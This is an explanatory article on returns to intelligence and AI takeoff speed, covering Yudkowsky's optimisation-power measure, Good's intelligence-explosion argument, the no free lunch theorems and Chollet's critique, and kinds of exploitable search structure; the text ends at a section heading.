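# Returns to intelligence across task domains and the speed of AI takeoff

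## What returns to intelligence and takeoff speed mean

*Returns to intelligence* are the improvement in results on a task that comes from making the problem-solver more capable. *Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Returns to intelligence in AI research matter for the speed of takeoff because AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If a more capable researcher, human or artificial, achieves much more in that work, each generation of systems could bring the next one sooner, and takeoff might last months. It could take decades if extra capability helps little or if progress is limited by something other than thinking.

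### Search problems and optimisation power

Much problem-solving can be described as search. A search problem consists of a set of candidates and an objective that ranks them. A chess player searches the legal moves for one that wins, and an engineer searches possible cars for one that is fast, cheap and safe. *Blind search* chooses which candidate to try next without using what earlier tries revealed about where the good ones lie. An *optimiser* is any process, with or without a mind, that finds candidates scoring high on the objective. People, algorithms and natural selection are all examples.

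Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI whose essays shaped much of the debate about takeoff, proposed a measure of what an optimiser achieves. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, began from the rarity of good outcomes. A Toyota Corolla contains something like 10²⁹ atoms, and almost no arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, let alone a vehicle as good as a Corolla. So take the outcome that the optimiser reached, count all the possible outcomes that rank at least as high, and divide by the number of possible outcomes of any rank. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. These chances soon become absurdly small, which is why Yudkowsky put them on a logarithmic scale:

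optimisation power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

Each further bit halves the size of the target. Twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million.

In a second post that October, *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky explained that the calculation requires a preference ordering over the outcomes and a measure on the space of outcomes, which for a finite set can be a simple count. Changing either one changes the number of bits. He conceded that nobody can work out the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems, and he offered the calculation as an ideal against which to judge rougher methods.

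For example, a lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible settings, and only one opens it. Whoever opens it has hit a target of one in 10,000, or 13.3 bits. If the maker picked the combination at random and nothing happens until all four digits are right, each wrong setting rules out only itself. A person who never repeats a setting then needs about 5,000 tries on average, however intelligent they are.

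Now suppose each dial clicks when it reaches the correct digit. The same person can find the digits one at a time. Each dial takes between one and ten tries, 5.5 on average, so the four together take about 22. The click turns one problem with 10,000 candidates into four problems with ten candidates each. Adding two more dials raises the number of tries from 5,000 to 500,000 for the silent lock, but only from 22 to 33 for the clicking lock.

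A regularity like the click is *exploitable structure*, meaning that an optimiser can, with the resources it has, use the results of earlier tests to choose the next candidate. (The no free lunch theorems extend the point about the silent lock to the average over all possible problems.) Structure can also come from outside the mechanism. If the owner of the silent lock had used a birthday as the combination, a burglar who guessed this could start with a few hundred settings and would again have an advantage over a child.

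Both locks take 13.3 bits to open because optimisation power measures how small a target somebody hit, not how hard it was to find. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, made this objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's first post. He wrote that a tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or a deceptive one.

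A reader of the second post raised the same objection with two tasks. In the first, a program must output ten million identical bits. Only two strings qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the program must output ten million bits that play as a pleasant song. Vastly more strings qualify, so success counts for fewer bits, yet the second program is hard to write, while a beginner can write the first in a few lines. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because a human reader sees the short program at once. A searcher who could only submit random strings and be told "pass" or "fail" would find the first task harder. That is correct, and it comes close to conceding Legg's point that a problem's difficulty depends on its structure and on whether the searcher can see that structure.

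Measuring optimisation in bits also fails to separate intelligence from other advantages. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now bring about more of what he wants than Einstein can, but nobody would call him more intelligent. Exhaustive search raises a similar problem, because with unlimited time it scores as well as any method can. Yudkowsky therefore divided optimisation power by the resources used, and defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many domains. By this standard he was willing to call evolution stupid, because it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species to produce a butterfly, even though human engineers cannot yet build one.

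The common measure for AI systems is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks (standard tests). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use it for their estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but warn that it has flaws.

### Returns on a task, returns on reinvestment, and takeoff speed

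Returns to intelligence depend on the task. They are zero at a fair roulette table, as one of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out, small at blackjack, and large at chess or Go. They can also be large at first and then fall to zero. With the clicking lock, someone who settles the dials one at a time needs 22 tries on average, compared with 5,000 for blind search. A more intelligent person notices that all four dials can turn at once, and if she can tell the clicks apart, she needs about 8.5. Nobody can improve on that average, however intelligent they are. So it makes little sense to ask how much more intelligence would help without specifying the task and the starting level.

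*Returns on reinvestment* measure how much further capability a system gains when it uses its existing capability to improve its successors. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, called these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and identified them as the key issue in the dispute. High returns on a task do not imply high returns on reinvestment. For example, a program's skill at chess may let it beat every human, but that skill doesn't help anyone write a better chess program. AI research is unusual among tasks because it produces a more capable problem-solver, which can then do AI research.

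Takeoff speed is measured in calendar time. A takeoff is *fast* if it lasts from weeks to about a year and *gradual* if it takes many years. Returns on reinvestment affect the speed but don't determine it alone. Each generation of systems might be far better than the last at designing its successor, but takeoff could still be gradual if each successor needs two years of factory-building before it can run. A fast takeoff could also happen without reinvestment. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, describes a "hardware overhang", in which the world already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems and lacks only the software. Once somebody writes the software, many of these systems could exist almost at once, even if no AI system had improved another.

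Takeoff speed also differs from *timelines*, meaning how long it will take advanced AI to arrive. A person can expect advanced AI in thirty years followed by a three-month takeoff, or advanced AI next year followed by a two-decade takeoff.

The terms for the feedback itself are used even less consistently. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems helping to develop better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. Economists led by Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation organisation METR report that some writers apply the term to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology ever developed, while others reserve it for full automation. The group therefore defines several narrower terms. AI research is *automatable* when AI can make technical improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not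 it is allowed to. *Self-sustaining acceleration* is AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human staff or computing power. An *intelligence explosion*, in their strict mathematical sense, is capability that goes to infinity in finite time. In looser use, it is self-improvement that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

One of these conditions can hold without the other. Companies could automate AI research completely and still see progress continue at a steady pace, or even slow down, if each new idea took more work to find than the last.

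### Speed and discontinuity

The speed of a takeoff is how long the change takes, and its continuity is whether the change follows the earlier trend. *Takeoff* therefore suggests thinking of continuity as a measure of surprise. People often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably.

A fast takeoff can be continuous. Suppose that the capability of AI systems, on some scale where doubling makes sense, doubles in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. The eighth doubling takes less than three days, but the curve has no jumps, and a forecaster who spotted the pattern early could have predicted when each doubling would happen. A gradual takeoff can also contain discontinuities. For example, AI might improve slowly for years, gain a decade's worth of progress in a week from one unexpected breakthrough, and then improve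 slowly again. Among past technologies, nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power, while computer processors improved fairly smoothly for decades.

The distinction affects how people can prepare. If progress is continuous, engineers can test safety measures on weaker systems and have some confidence that the results will hold for stronger ones, even if they have little time to test. After a discontinuity, they may have plenty of time but no relevant experience. A "slow" takeoff can still be fast in the ordinary sense. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whose account of slow takeoff many later writers adopted, compared it to the Industrial Revolution running ten to a hundred times faster.

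### Good's argument and its unstated premises

The argument for a fast takeoff through self-improvement goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that once people have a good enough machine they can set it to design a better one, and that "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". Good (1962) described how this might happen. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would then cost many times more, but one with that of the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

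The most widely quoted version of the intelligence explosion argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually cited as 1965). The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

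Good's argument is valid as far as the claim that the machine could design a better one. If the machine surpasses humans at everything, it surpasses them at designing machines, and if humans could build it, then it can presumably build something better. But "better" could mean one per cent better after ten years of work. The argument needs four premises that Good left unstated to get from there to an explosion in machine design, and from that explosion to a world in which AI far exceeds people generally.

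1. AI research has exploitable structure. If better designs lay scattered among the bad ones like the combination of the silent lock, a brilliant machine would have to try them one after another, as a dull one would.

2. Improvements do not get harder to find faster than the improver gets better at finding them. Suppose that the first redesign adds ten points of capability, the second five, the third two and a half, and so on by halves. The machine goes on improving itself for ever, and its total gain never reaches twenty points.

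3. Other inputs do not bind. Researchers need computers to run experiments on, data to train systems with, and time for the training to finish. Any of these could be a *bottleneck*, an input whose scarcity limits output however much of the other inputs one adds. If a new system takes four months to train, a designer who thinks of it in an afternoon still waits four months to see whether it works.

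4. Gains in AI research carry over to other fields. Good's definition hides this premise, because it makes the first machine superior at everything from the start. Real systems might surpass people at improving AI long before they surpass them at medicine or diplomacy, and might then keep improving mostly at the former.

Current writers dispute individual premises. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's "unquestionably" as an example of treating full automation as sufficient for an intelligence explosion. They answer that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or bottlenecks interrupt the feedback, which puts the second and third premises in question. They also distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving AI, from the "broad" ones on which most economic effects depend. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes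 the same passage from Good and disputes a version of the fourth premise that applies within AI research. Recent systems have become much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, but he argues that this does not show they are advancing in the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

Good's conclusion needs all four premises to hold at once. If each were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the probability of all four would be about 41 per cent. The premises are probably not independent, though, and they are matters of degree. Ideas may get harder to find only after several rounds of improvement, and a shortage of computers may end when somebody builds more. A fast takeoff requires the premises to hold only until AI is far beyond human ability.

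## The no free lunch theorems

The no free lunch theorems are mathematical results about search. In the best-known version, all search methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that learns from its earlier tries has no advantage over blind search. François Chollet, an AI researcher, cited the theorems in 2017 in arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

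### Wolpert and Macready's theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, start from a finite set X of candidates and a finite set Y of possible scores. A problem is a function f that gives every candidate a score. With |X| candidates and |Y| scores there are |Y|^|X| such functions. A search method looks at one candidate, learns its score, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose the next. After m looks it has a sequence of m scores, s. The theorem is that for any two methods a and b, any m and any s,

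Σ P(s | f, m, a) = Σ P(s | f, m, b),

where both sums run over all the functions f. For a method that makes no random choices, P is one if the method gets the scores s on that function and zero if it doesn't, so each sum simply counts functions. Every method therefore gets every possible sequence of scores on the same number of functions. Any measure of success that depends only on the scores, such as the best score so far, has the same average for all of them. A method that climbs towards higher scores finds the highest no sooner, on average, than one that climbs downhill.

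The theorem assumes that X and Y are finite, which is true of anything that runs on a digital computer. It also assumes that repeated looks at the same candidate don't count and that every function has equal weight in the average. It measures effort only by the number of looks, so a method that computes for a year between looks ranks the same as one that answers at once. Finally, it covers only methods that learn about the problem by scoring whole candidates, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who can take the silent lock apart and read the combination off the mechanism.

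Wolpert and Macready prove the theorem by induction on the number of candidates tried. Whichever candidate a method tries first, exactly |Y|^(|X|−1) functions give it any particular score, because the scores of all the other candidates can vary freely. Now suppose that |Y|^(|X|−m) functions would produce the scores s in a method's first m tries. The next candidate is new, so every possible score for it occurs equally often among those functions, and |Y|^(|X|−m−1) of them give any particular one. This number doesn't depend on which candidate the method chose or why, so the count is the same for all methods at every stage.

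The theorems assume that every possible function occurs equally often. Under that assumption, the scores already seen carry no information about the scores not yet seen, so even a method that can learn from experience cannot use past scores to predict later ones.

### Three candidates and eight functions

The smallest useful case has three candidates in a row (left, middle and right) and two possible scores, 0 and 1, so there are 2³ = 8 functions from candidates to scores. The aim is to find a candidate that scores 1. The table shows how many candidates a search must check going from left to right and from right to left.

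| Scores (left, middle, right) | Never decreases? | Looks, left to right | Looks, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | yes | never | never |
| 0 0 1 | yes | 3 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | no | 2 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | no | 1 | 3 |
| 1 0 1 | no | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 0 | no | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

Each order finds a 1 on the first look for four functions, on the second for two, and on the third for one. The remaining function has no 1. The two orders do well on different functions, but their totals are the same, and so are those of any other method that never looks at the same place twice. Wherever such a method looks first, four functions have a 1 there. Of the other four, two have a 1 at whichever place it looks next, so it finds a 1 within two looks on six of the eight functions. A method that used both looks on the same place would find a 1 on only four, which is why the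 theorem has to exclude repeats from the count.

Now suppose that the scores never decrease from left to right. Only four functions remain: 000, 001, 011 and 111. Starting at the right finds a 1 immediately in three of them, while starting at the left does so in only one, so the restriction gives starting at the right an advantage. On the four excluded functions, the counts are reversed.

The person who starts at the right must also know that the scores never decrease. Someone who knew only that the problem had *some* structure could just as well guess that the scores never increase, and would then start at the wrong end. Wolpert and Macready grant that no practitioner faces a class of problems in which all functions are equally likely, but they insist that structure justifies the choice of a method only if somebody knows what the structure is and builds it into the method. They picture good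 performance as alignment between a method and the problems it meets. Their example is the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), for which years of research have produced algorithms aligned with the cases that interest researchers. Marshall and Hinton (2009) write in *Beyond No Free Lunch* that nobody can expect a problem-solver with no information about the problem to beat random search.

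### The exact condition for a tie

A tie does not require averaging over *all* functions. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all methods tie, on every measure of success, exactly when the functions considered are equally likely and form a set that is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives a function in the set. The three functions with a single 1 (001, 010 and 100) form a closed set. The four non-decreasing functions do not, because swapping the ends of 001 gives 100, which is not in the set.

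The set of all silent locks with one correct setting is also closed under permutation. For such sets, Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, give the average number of tries needed to find one of n good candidates among |X| as (|X| + 1)/(n + 1), whatever the search method. The silent lock's average of about 5,000 tries follows from this formula with n = 1.

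Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, proved that closed sets are a negligible fraction of all possible sets of functions. In the three-candidate case, a closed set that contains one function with two 1s must contain all three such functions. Every closed set is therefore made from four groups: the functions with no 1s, one, two or three. These groups combine into 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets, or about 6 per cent. With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 non-empty sets are closed, and with five, about one in 68 million.

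This count is weak evidence on its own, because real problems aren't sets of functions picked at random. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that the closed sets might be exactly the ones that matter. They answer that in most practical problems some candidates are neighbours of others, and the scores of neighbours are constrained in some way. For instance, if the best candidate is never right next to the worst, the set cannot be closed, because some shuffle of the scores will put the two side by side. Almost any limit on how rugged a problem may be has the same effect. This argument is much better than the count because it starts from a property that real problems visibly have.

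Failing the condition guarantees very little, however. Deleting one function whose scores are not all the same from the set of all functions on a thousand candidates leaves a set that is no longer closed, but it gives no method a noticeable advantage. Igel and Toussaint joke that breaking the condition ensures only the possibility of a "Free Appetizer". Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016), in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, add that if a set isn't closed, methods must differ on some measure of success, but not necessarily the one the searcher cares about.

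Igel and Toussaint's later paper extends the condition to functions that are not equally likely. All methods then perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that have the same scores in a different arrangement are equally probable. A probability distribution chosen at random meets this condition with probability zero. Experimenters still have to check whether it holds when they compare algorithms. Sroka (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, uses exhaustive runs on 0-or-1 functions to study when the theorem's average stops reflecting benchmark results.

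### Random functions and simple ones

Giving equal weight to every function amounts to near-certainty that the problem is noise, even though it sounds neutral. Take a function that gives each of 1,000 candidates a score of 0 or 1. Its scores, written in a row, form a string of 1,000 bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million 1s, while a record of a million coin tosses would probably need a program about a million bits long. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. An average over all functions is therefore almost entirely an average over functions that can't be described much more briefly than by listing their scores.

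Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that objects of this kind are extremely rare in practice, and that the learning problems people care about share a great deal of structure, to which neural networks are well suited. They study supervised learning, in which a program sees some labelled examples and has to label the rest. The no free lunch theorem for learning covers only errors on examples outside the training data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) says this restriction corresponds to counting only new candidates in search.

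Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, illustrate the effect of equal weights on a learner with the colour of the sky. Suppose people have classified the sky as blue for the last thousand years. If all possible histories of its colour are equally likely, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Lattimore and Hutter propose replacing equal weights with a *simplicity prior*. A prior is a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any data. In this one, a function's weight roughly halves for each extra bit in the shortest program that computes it. This corresponds to feeding a computer random coin tosses as a program and seeing which function it computes. The prior favours simple functions without preferring any one kind of simple function.

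Under this prior the tie disappears, though Lattimore and Hutter call their general proof of an advantage "unfortunately extremely weak". They prove a stronger result for a method that picks the simplest function that fits the training data. If the shortest description of a function on a million examples takes 500 bits, and the learner sees the labels of a randomly chosen tenth of the examples, their bound puts the learner's error on the rest at roughly 1 per cent, ignoring constants. The method can fail when the examples are not chosen at random. If the labels depend only on whether the first binary digit is 0 or 1, and the learner sees only examples that start with 0, the simplest hypothesis is that all labels are the same, and the learner will mislabel every example that starts with 1. The method also cannot be run exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general,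 but ordinary compression software can approximate it.

Simplicity helps much less with search than with prediction. Matthew Streeter showed in 2003 that, under some technical conditions, a simplicity prior gives some search methods an advantage over others. Everitt and colleagues found an easier proof, which uses two functions that each equal 1 at a single candidate and 0 everywhere else. In one function that candidate is the first on the list, which takes few bits to describe, and in the other it is a candidate with no short description. Shuffling the candidates turns one function into the other, but the simplicity prior gives the two functions different weights, so the condition for search methods to tie fails.

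Everitt and colleagues then proved that the advantage is limited. Even under the simplicity prior, the expected number of looks needed to find the best candidate grows in proportion to the number of candidates, whatever the method. This is because some simple functions are still hard to search. A needle-in-a-haystack function, with a single 1 among a million 0s, is simple because about 20 bits are enough to give the position of the 1, but it is as hard to search as the silent lock. The constant of proportionality may still be tiny, and one method may be far faster than another. Everitt and colleagues say the result is mainly of theoretical importance, but they conclude that Kolmogorov complexity cannot be used alone to distinguish hard searches from easy ones, and that another criterion is needed.

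The simplicity prior is also open to challenge. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Changing the language alters it by at most a constant, which hardly matters for long strings, but Lattimore and Hutter concede that the effect can be fairly large for short ones. If a change of language made one program 100 bits longer and left another unchanged, their relative weights would shift by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰. The prior also needs a reason to believe that simple functions are more likely in the world. Everitt and colleagues assume that some unknown computer program generated the function, based on the common view that the universe is computable, but that is a claim about the world that mathematics alone can't establish. Wolpert and Macready point out that algorithms tie again if one averages over all possible *priors* instead of all functions, so a sceptic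 can raise the same objection to the choice of prior.

No theorem can refute this scepticism, but it applies to far more than search algorithms. Someone who accepts it has no reason to expect a blue sky tomorrow or to trust that bridges will stay up. It therefore gives no special reason to doubt that AI systems will become very capable.

### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

Chollet, who created the widely used neural network library Keras, used the theorem in his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. The essay argues that the kind of explosion Good described, started by a "seed AI" slightly better than humans at solving problems, is impossible. The relevant part of the argument has four steps.

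1. No problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.
2. There is therefore no such thing as general intelligence, and intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem.
3. The intelligent systems we know are in fact highly specialised: Go programs for Go, octopuses for being octopuses, humans for being human.
4. Intelligence that depends on a particular body, environment, upbringing and problem cannot grow without limit through changes to the brain alone, any more than a factory can raise its output just by speeding up the conveyor belt.

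Yudkowsky replied to the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepts the mathematics behind the claim about all possible problems but disagrees with Chollet about what follows from it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also accepts the mathematics, but he called the theorem trivial in a blog post and was "profoundly annoyed" to see anyone use it to draw conclusions about AI.

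Yudkowsky denies that the no free lunch theorems rule out general intelligence, and his main example is a coin of unknown bias. If the coin has come up heads M times and tails N times, Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability of heads on the next toss at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After four heads and no tails, that is 5/6. A forecaster who treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely, as the no free lunch average does, still gives even odds on the next toss after a thousand heads in a row. A third forecaster, who always answers 73 per cent, is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias but bad for most others.

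Laplace's rule is more general than the fixed answer. It soon does nearly as well on the 73 per cent coin, and it also works on a coin that comes up heads 7 per cent of the time. It loses little on a fair coin, because its forecasts soon settle near 50 per cent. A human is more general still and sees the pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would settle on a one-third chance of heads. Averaged over all possible sequences, none of the three forecasters can expect to beat even odds, but their performance differs greatly in a world where patterns tend to continue. The example shows that one method can be more general than another on the problems that occur, even though no method is best on all possible problems.

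Chollet supports his claim about specialisation with a thought experiment in which a newborn human brain, placed in the body of an octopus, might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answers that humans have walked on the Moon, where none of their ancestors lived, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for reasoning from past experience to work there. He allows that the brain's control of movement may be narrow, which he regards as an empirical question. But he expects people could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, as they have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft.

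Yudkowsky agrees that any learner needs *some* experience to get from general abilities to a specific problem, but he objects that nothing in the theorem shows the amount to be large. An AI that needed three days to master an octopus body would depend on its environment, as Chollet says, but that dependence would hardly hold it back. As evidence, Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in three days by playing against itself and surpassed everything that humans knew about the game. This shows that the amount of experience can be small in at least one case. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games without interacting with the outside world, so it is about as favourable a case as anyone could choose. Whether this kind of skill carries over to other tasks is a separate question. Yudkowsky notes that someone might draw a sharp distinction between Go and the more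 general problems that humans solve, but he sees no reason to do so and says he knows of no theorem that settles the question.

The strongest objection to Chollet's use of the theorem is that the same reasoning would rule out the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees. The two species also do equally well on average over all possible problems, yet humans have built rockets and chimpanzees have not. Yudkowsky tests many arguments against superhuman AI with this comparison, and the no free lunch argument fails the test. Chollet's essay also contains arguments about bottlenecks and the pace of science, which don't depend on the theorem.

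Yudkowsky says he is not trying to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion, and his examples fall short of it. The coin tosses are about prediction, where a preference for simple patterns helps a lot. An AI that improves AI also has to search for better designs, and Everitt and colleagues' needles show that a search can be hopeless even in a simple and orderly world. The theorem doesn't settle whether better AI designs are hidden like needles or lie close to the designs that researchers already have. It also has no bearing on speed, because it is about the number of looks a search needs, not the time they take. Even with the silent lock, where no method beats another, a machine that can try a thousand settings in the time a person needs for one will open the door in about a thousandth of the time.

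## What makes a problem's structure exploitable

The regularities that let a searcher beat blind search are of several kinds, and many real problems have more than one of them.

### Kinds of structure

A problem is *smooth* if neighbouring candidates have similar scores. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 settings, and its output rises steadily to a single peak and then falls steadily. An engineer who compares two settings can rule out every setting beyond the worse one, on the side away from the better one. If she chooses her settings well, she can find the peak in at most 15 tests, while blind search needs about 500 on average just to land on it. If the output had several peaks, the same method could lead her to one that isn't the highest.

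A problem has *separable parts* if the best choice for one part doesn't depend on the choices for the others. A dish with ten ingredients, each available in ten varieties, allows ten billion combinations. If each ingredient adds its own amount to the quality of the dish, a cook can vary one ingredient at a time and find the best combination in 91 tastings, one for the starting recipe and nine for each ingredient. If the ingredients interact, this method may miss the best combination.

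*Compressible regularity* means that a short rule generates a long list. If a row of 1,000 lamps repeats a pattern every seven lamps, an observer who knows this can look at seven and infer the other 993. One who doesn't has to discover the rule first, which may be the hard part.

In some problems, a solver can get *feedback on partial solutions*. In the eight queens puzzle, the player must place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. With one queen in each column, there are about 16.8 million full arrangements. But a player who fills the columns in order can see when two queens clash before the board is full, and can rule out every arrangement that contains the clash. A computer that works this way finds all 92 solutions after trying 15,720 placements of a single queen.

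Finally, a problem may be *similar to problems already solved*. If half of all safe owners never change the factory combination, a locksmith who knows this can open half of all safes on the first try. Somebody had to collect that knowledge, but the work doesn't have to be repeated for each new safe. The knowledge is useless or even harmful if the new safe only looks like the old ones.

### How much an observation can help

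A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and identifying one setting among 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits, so no method can be sure of finding the right setting with fewer than 14 such questions. Fourteen are enough if the settings are numbered and each answer shows whether the right one is higher or lower. The silent lock also gives yes-or-no answers, but its first "no" rules out only one of the 10,000 settings and so carries only about 0.00014 bits.

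Observing one bit before acting can at most double a searcher's best available chance of success, and observing N bits can multiply it by at most 2^N. This is because a rival who observes nothing can guess the N bits at random and then do whatever the searcher would have done on seeing them. The guess is right with probability 1/2^N, so the rival succeeds at least 1/2^N times as often as the searcher.

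Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a related limit for devices that control a physical system. They measure success by the fall in *entropy*, which is uncertainty about the system's state in bits: 10 bits if 1,024 states are equally likely, and zero if the state is certain. An *open-loop* controller acts without looking at the system, and a *closed-loop* controller measures it first. The theorem is

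ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

where each ΔH is the entropy that the controller removes, with ΔH_open the most that any open-loop controller could remove. I(X; C) is the *mutual information* between system and controller, or how many bits the controller's measurement reveals about the system.

Their example is a single switch, equally likely to be on or off, which the controller can either flip or leave alone. Without looking, the controller cannot make either position more likely. Looking gives it one bit of information, which lets it make sure the switch ends up off and so removes one bit of entropy.

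This bound limits only the extra benefit of observing the switch. A controller with a reset button that turns the switch off from either position would need no information to do so, as Touchette and Lloyd point out. Entropy reduction also doesn't measure value, since a controller that always leaves the switch in the wrong position removes as much entropy as one that always leaves it in the right position. The bound applies to a single action, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) makes explicit. Delvenne and Sandberg later broadened the analysis from entropy to more general costs, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021).

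A subtler mistake is to read ΔH_open as the most uncertainty a controller without information can remove from the actual starting situation. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, defines it as the maximum over all starting situations. Suppose a machine with 1,024 states starts in a random one. It has two control panels, each with a button for every state, but a coin toss has decided which panel works, and the buttons on the other do nothing. The initial uncertainty is 11 bits, ten for the state and one for the panel. A controller who presses a button without looking removes 5 bits on average, because the button works half the time. One who first learns which panel works removes 10, so one bit of information adds five. This is consistent with the theorem because the maximum includes starting situations in which the working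 panel is already certain. ΔH_open is therefore at least 10 bits, and the limit with one bit of information is at least 11.

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth asked a similar question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* (2023). He measured optimisation as the number of bits an agent's actions can transmit to the outcome, as if through a noisy channel, and conjectured that observing N bits of the noise raises this number by at most N. The two-panel machine is a counterexample. Someone who presses buttons without knowing which panel works can transmit about 4 bits through the machine's final state. Learning which panel works takes one bit of observation and lets them transmit all 10. But that bit only raises the chance of reaching one chosen state from about a half to one, which is the doubling that the guessing argument allows. So how much one bit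 can unlock depends on how one measures optimisation, and a limit that holds for one measure can be badly wrong for another.

### Information that nobody can use

None of these bounds accounts for the amount of computation required. AES, the cipher that protects most internet traffic, encrypts text in 128-bit blocks using a secret key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An eavesdropper who has two blocks of text and their encrypted versions almost certainly has enough information to identify the key, because a given wrong key would fit both blocks with a probability of only about one in 2²⁵⁶. But no known method can find the key in practice. A machine that tested a billion billion keys a second would need about five trillion years on average. A shortcut that Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger published in 2011 reduces the work by a factor of only about four.

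This is why the definition of exploitable structure requires that the optimiser have enough resources to use it. A searcher who knows the right algorithm might be able to exploit data that is useless to one who doesn't. Nobody has proved that the AES cipher has no fast shortcut. Even a proof that some family of ciphers stays secure as keys grow longer would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

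A search can be proved difficult when the searcher can only submit candidates and learn whether they are right. If one of N candidates is correct, an ordinary computer has a q/N chance of finding it in q different tries. Lov Grover showed in 1996 that a quantum computer needs only about 0.79 × √N tries, or 79 for a lock with 10,000 settings. It tests a blend of all the candidates at once. Each candidate has an *amplitude*, a number whose square is the probability of reading out that candidate at the end. The right candidate's amplitude starts at 1/√N, and each try at first adds about 2/√N, so the number of tries needed grows with √N instead of N. The computer has to run the test internally, so the method wouldn't work on an actual padlock.

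Grover's quantum method searches an unstructured set in a number of iterations proportional to the square root of the set's size. Bennett, Bernstein, Brassard and Vazirani proved in 1997 that no quantum method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Finding a 128-bit AES key with Grover's method would still take more than 10¹⁹ sequential iterations.

Much larger quantum gains exist for some problems. Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers is exponentially faster than any known ordinary method because it exploits a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. In *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (first version 2009), Aaronson and Ambainis asked when such gains are possible. They considered problems whose answer stays the same when the inputs are shuffled and the values relabeled, such as whether a list contains a repeated entry. If there are enough possible values,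 a quantum computer needs at least roughly the seventh root of the number of queries that an ordinary one needs. This rules out an exponential gain but not a large one. They also argued that, if an unproved conjecture about polynomials is true, a quantum computer can have no exponential advantage in queries on most random inputs.

All these limits, like the no free lunch theorems, count only queries, so they don't apply to a codebreaker who can study the published design of AES.

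### Evolution as a search

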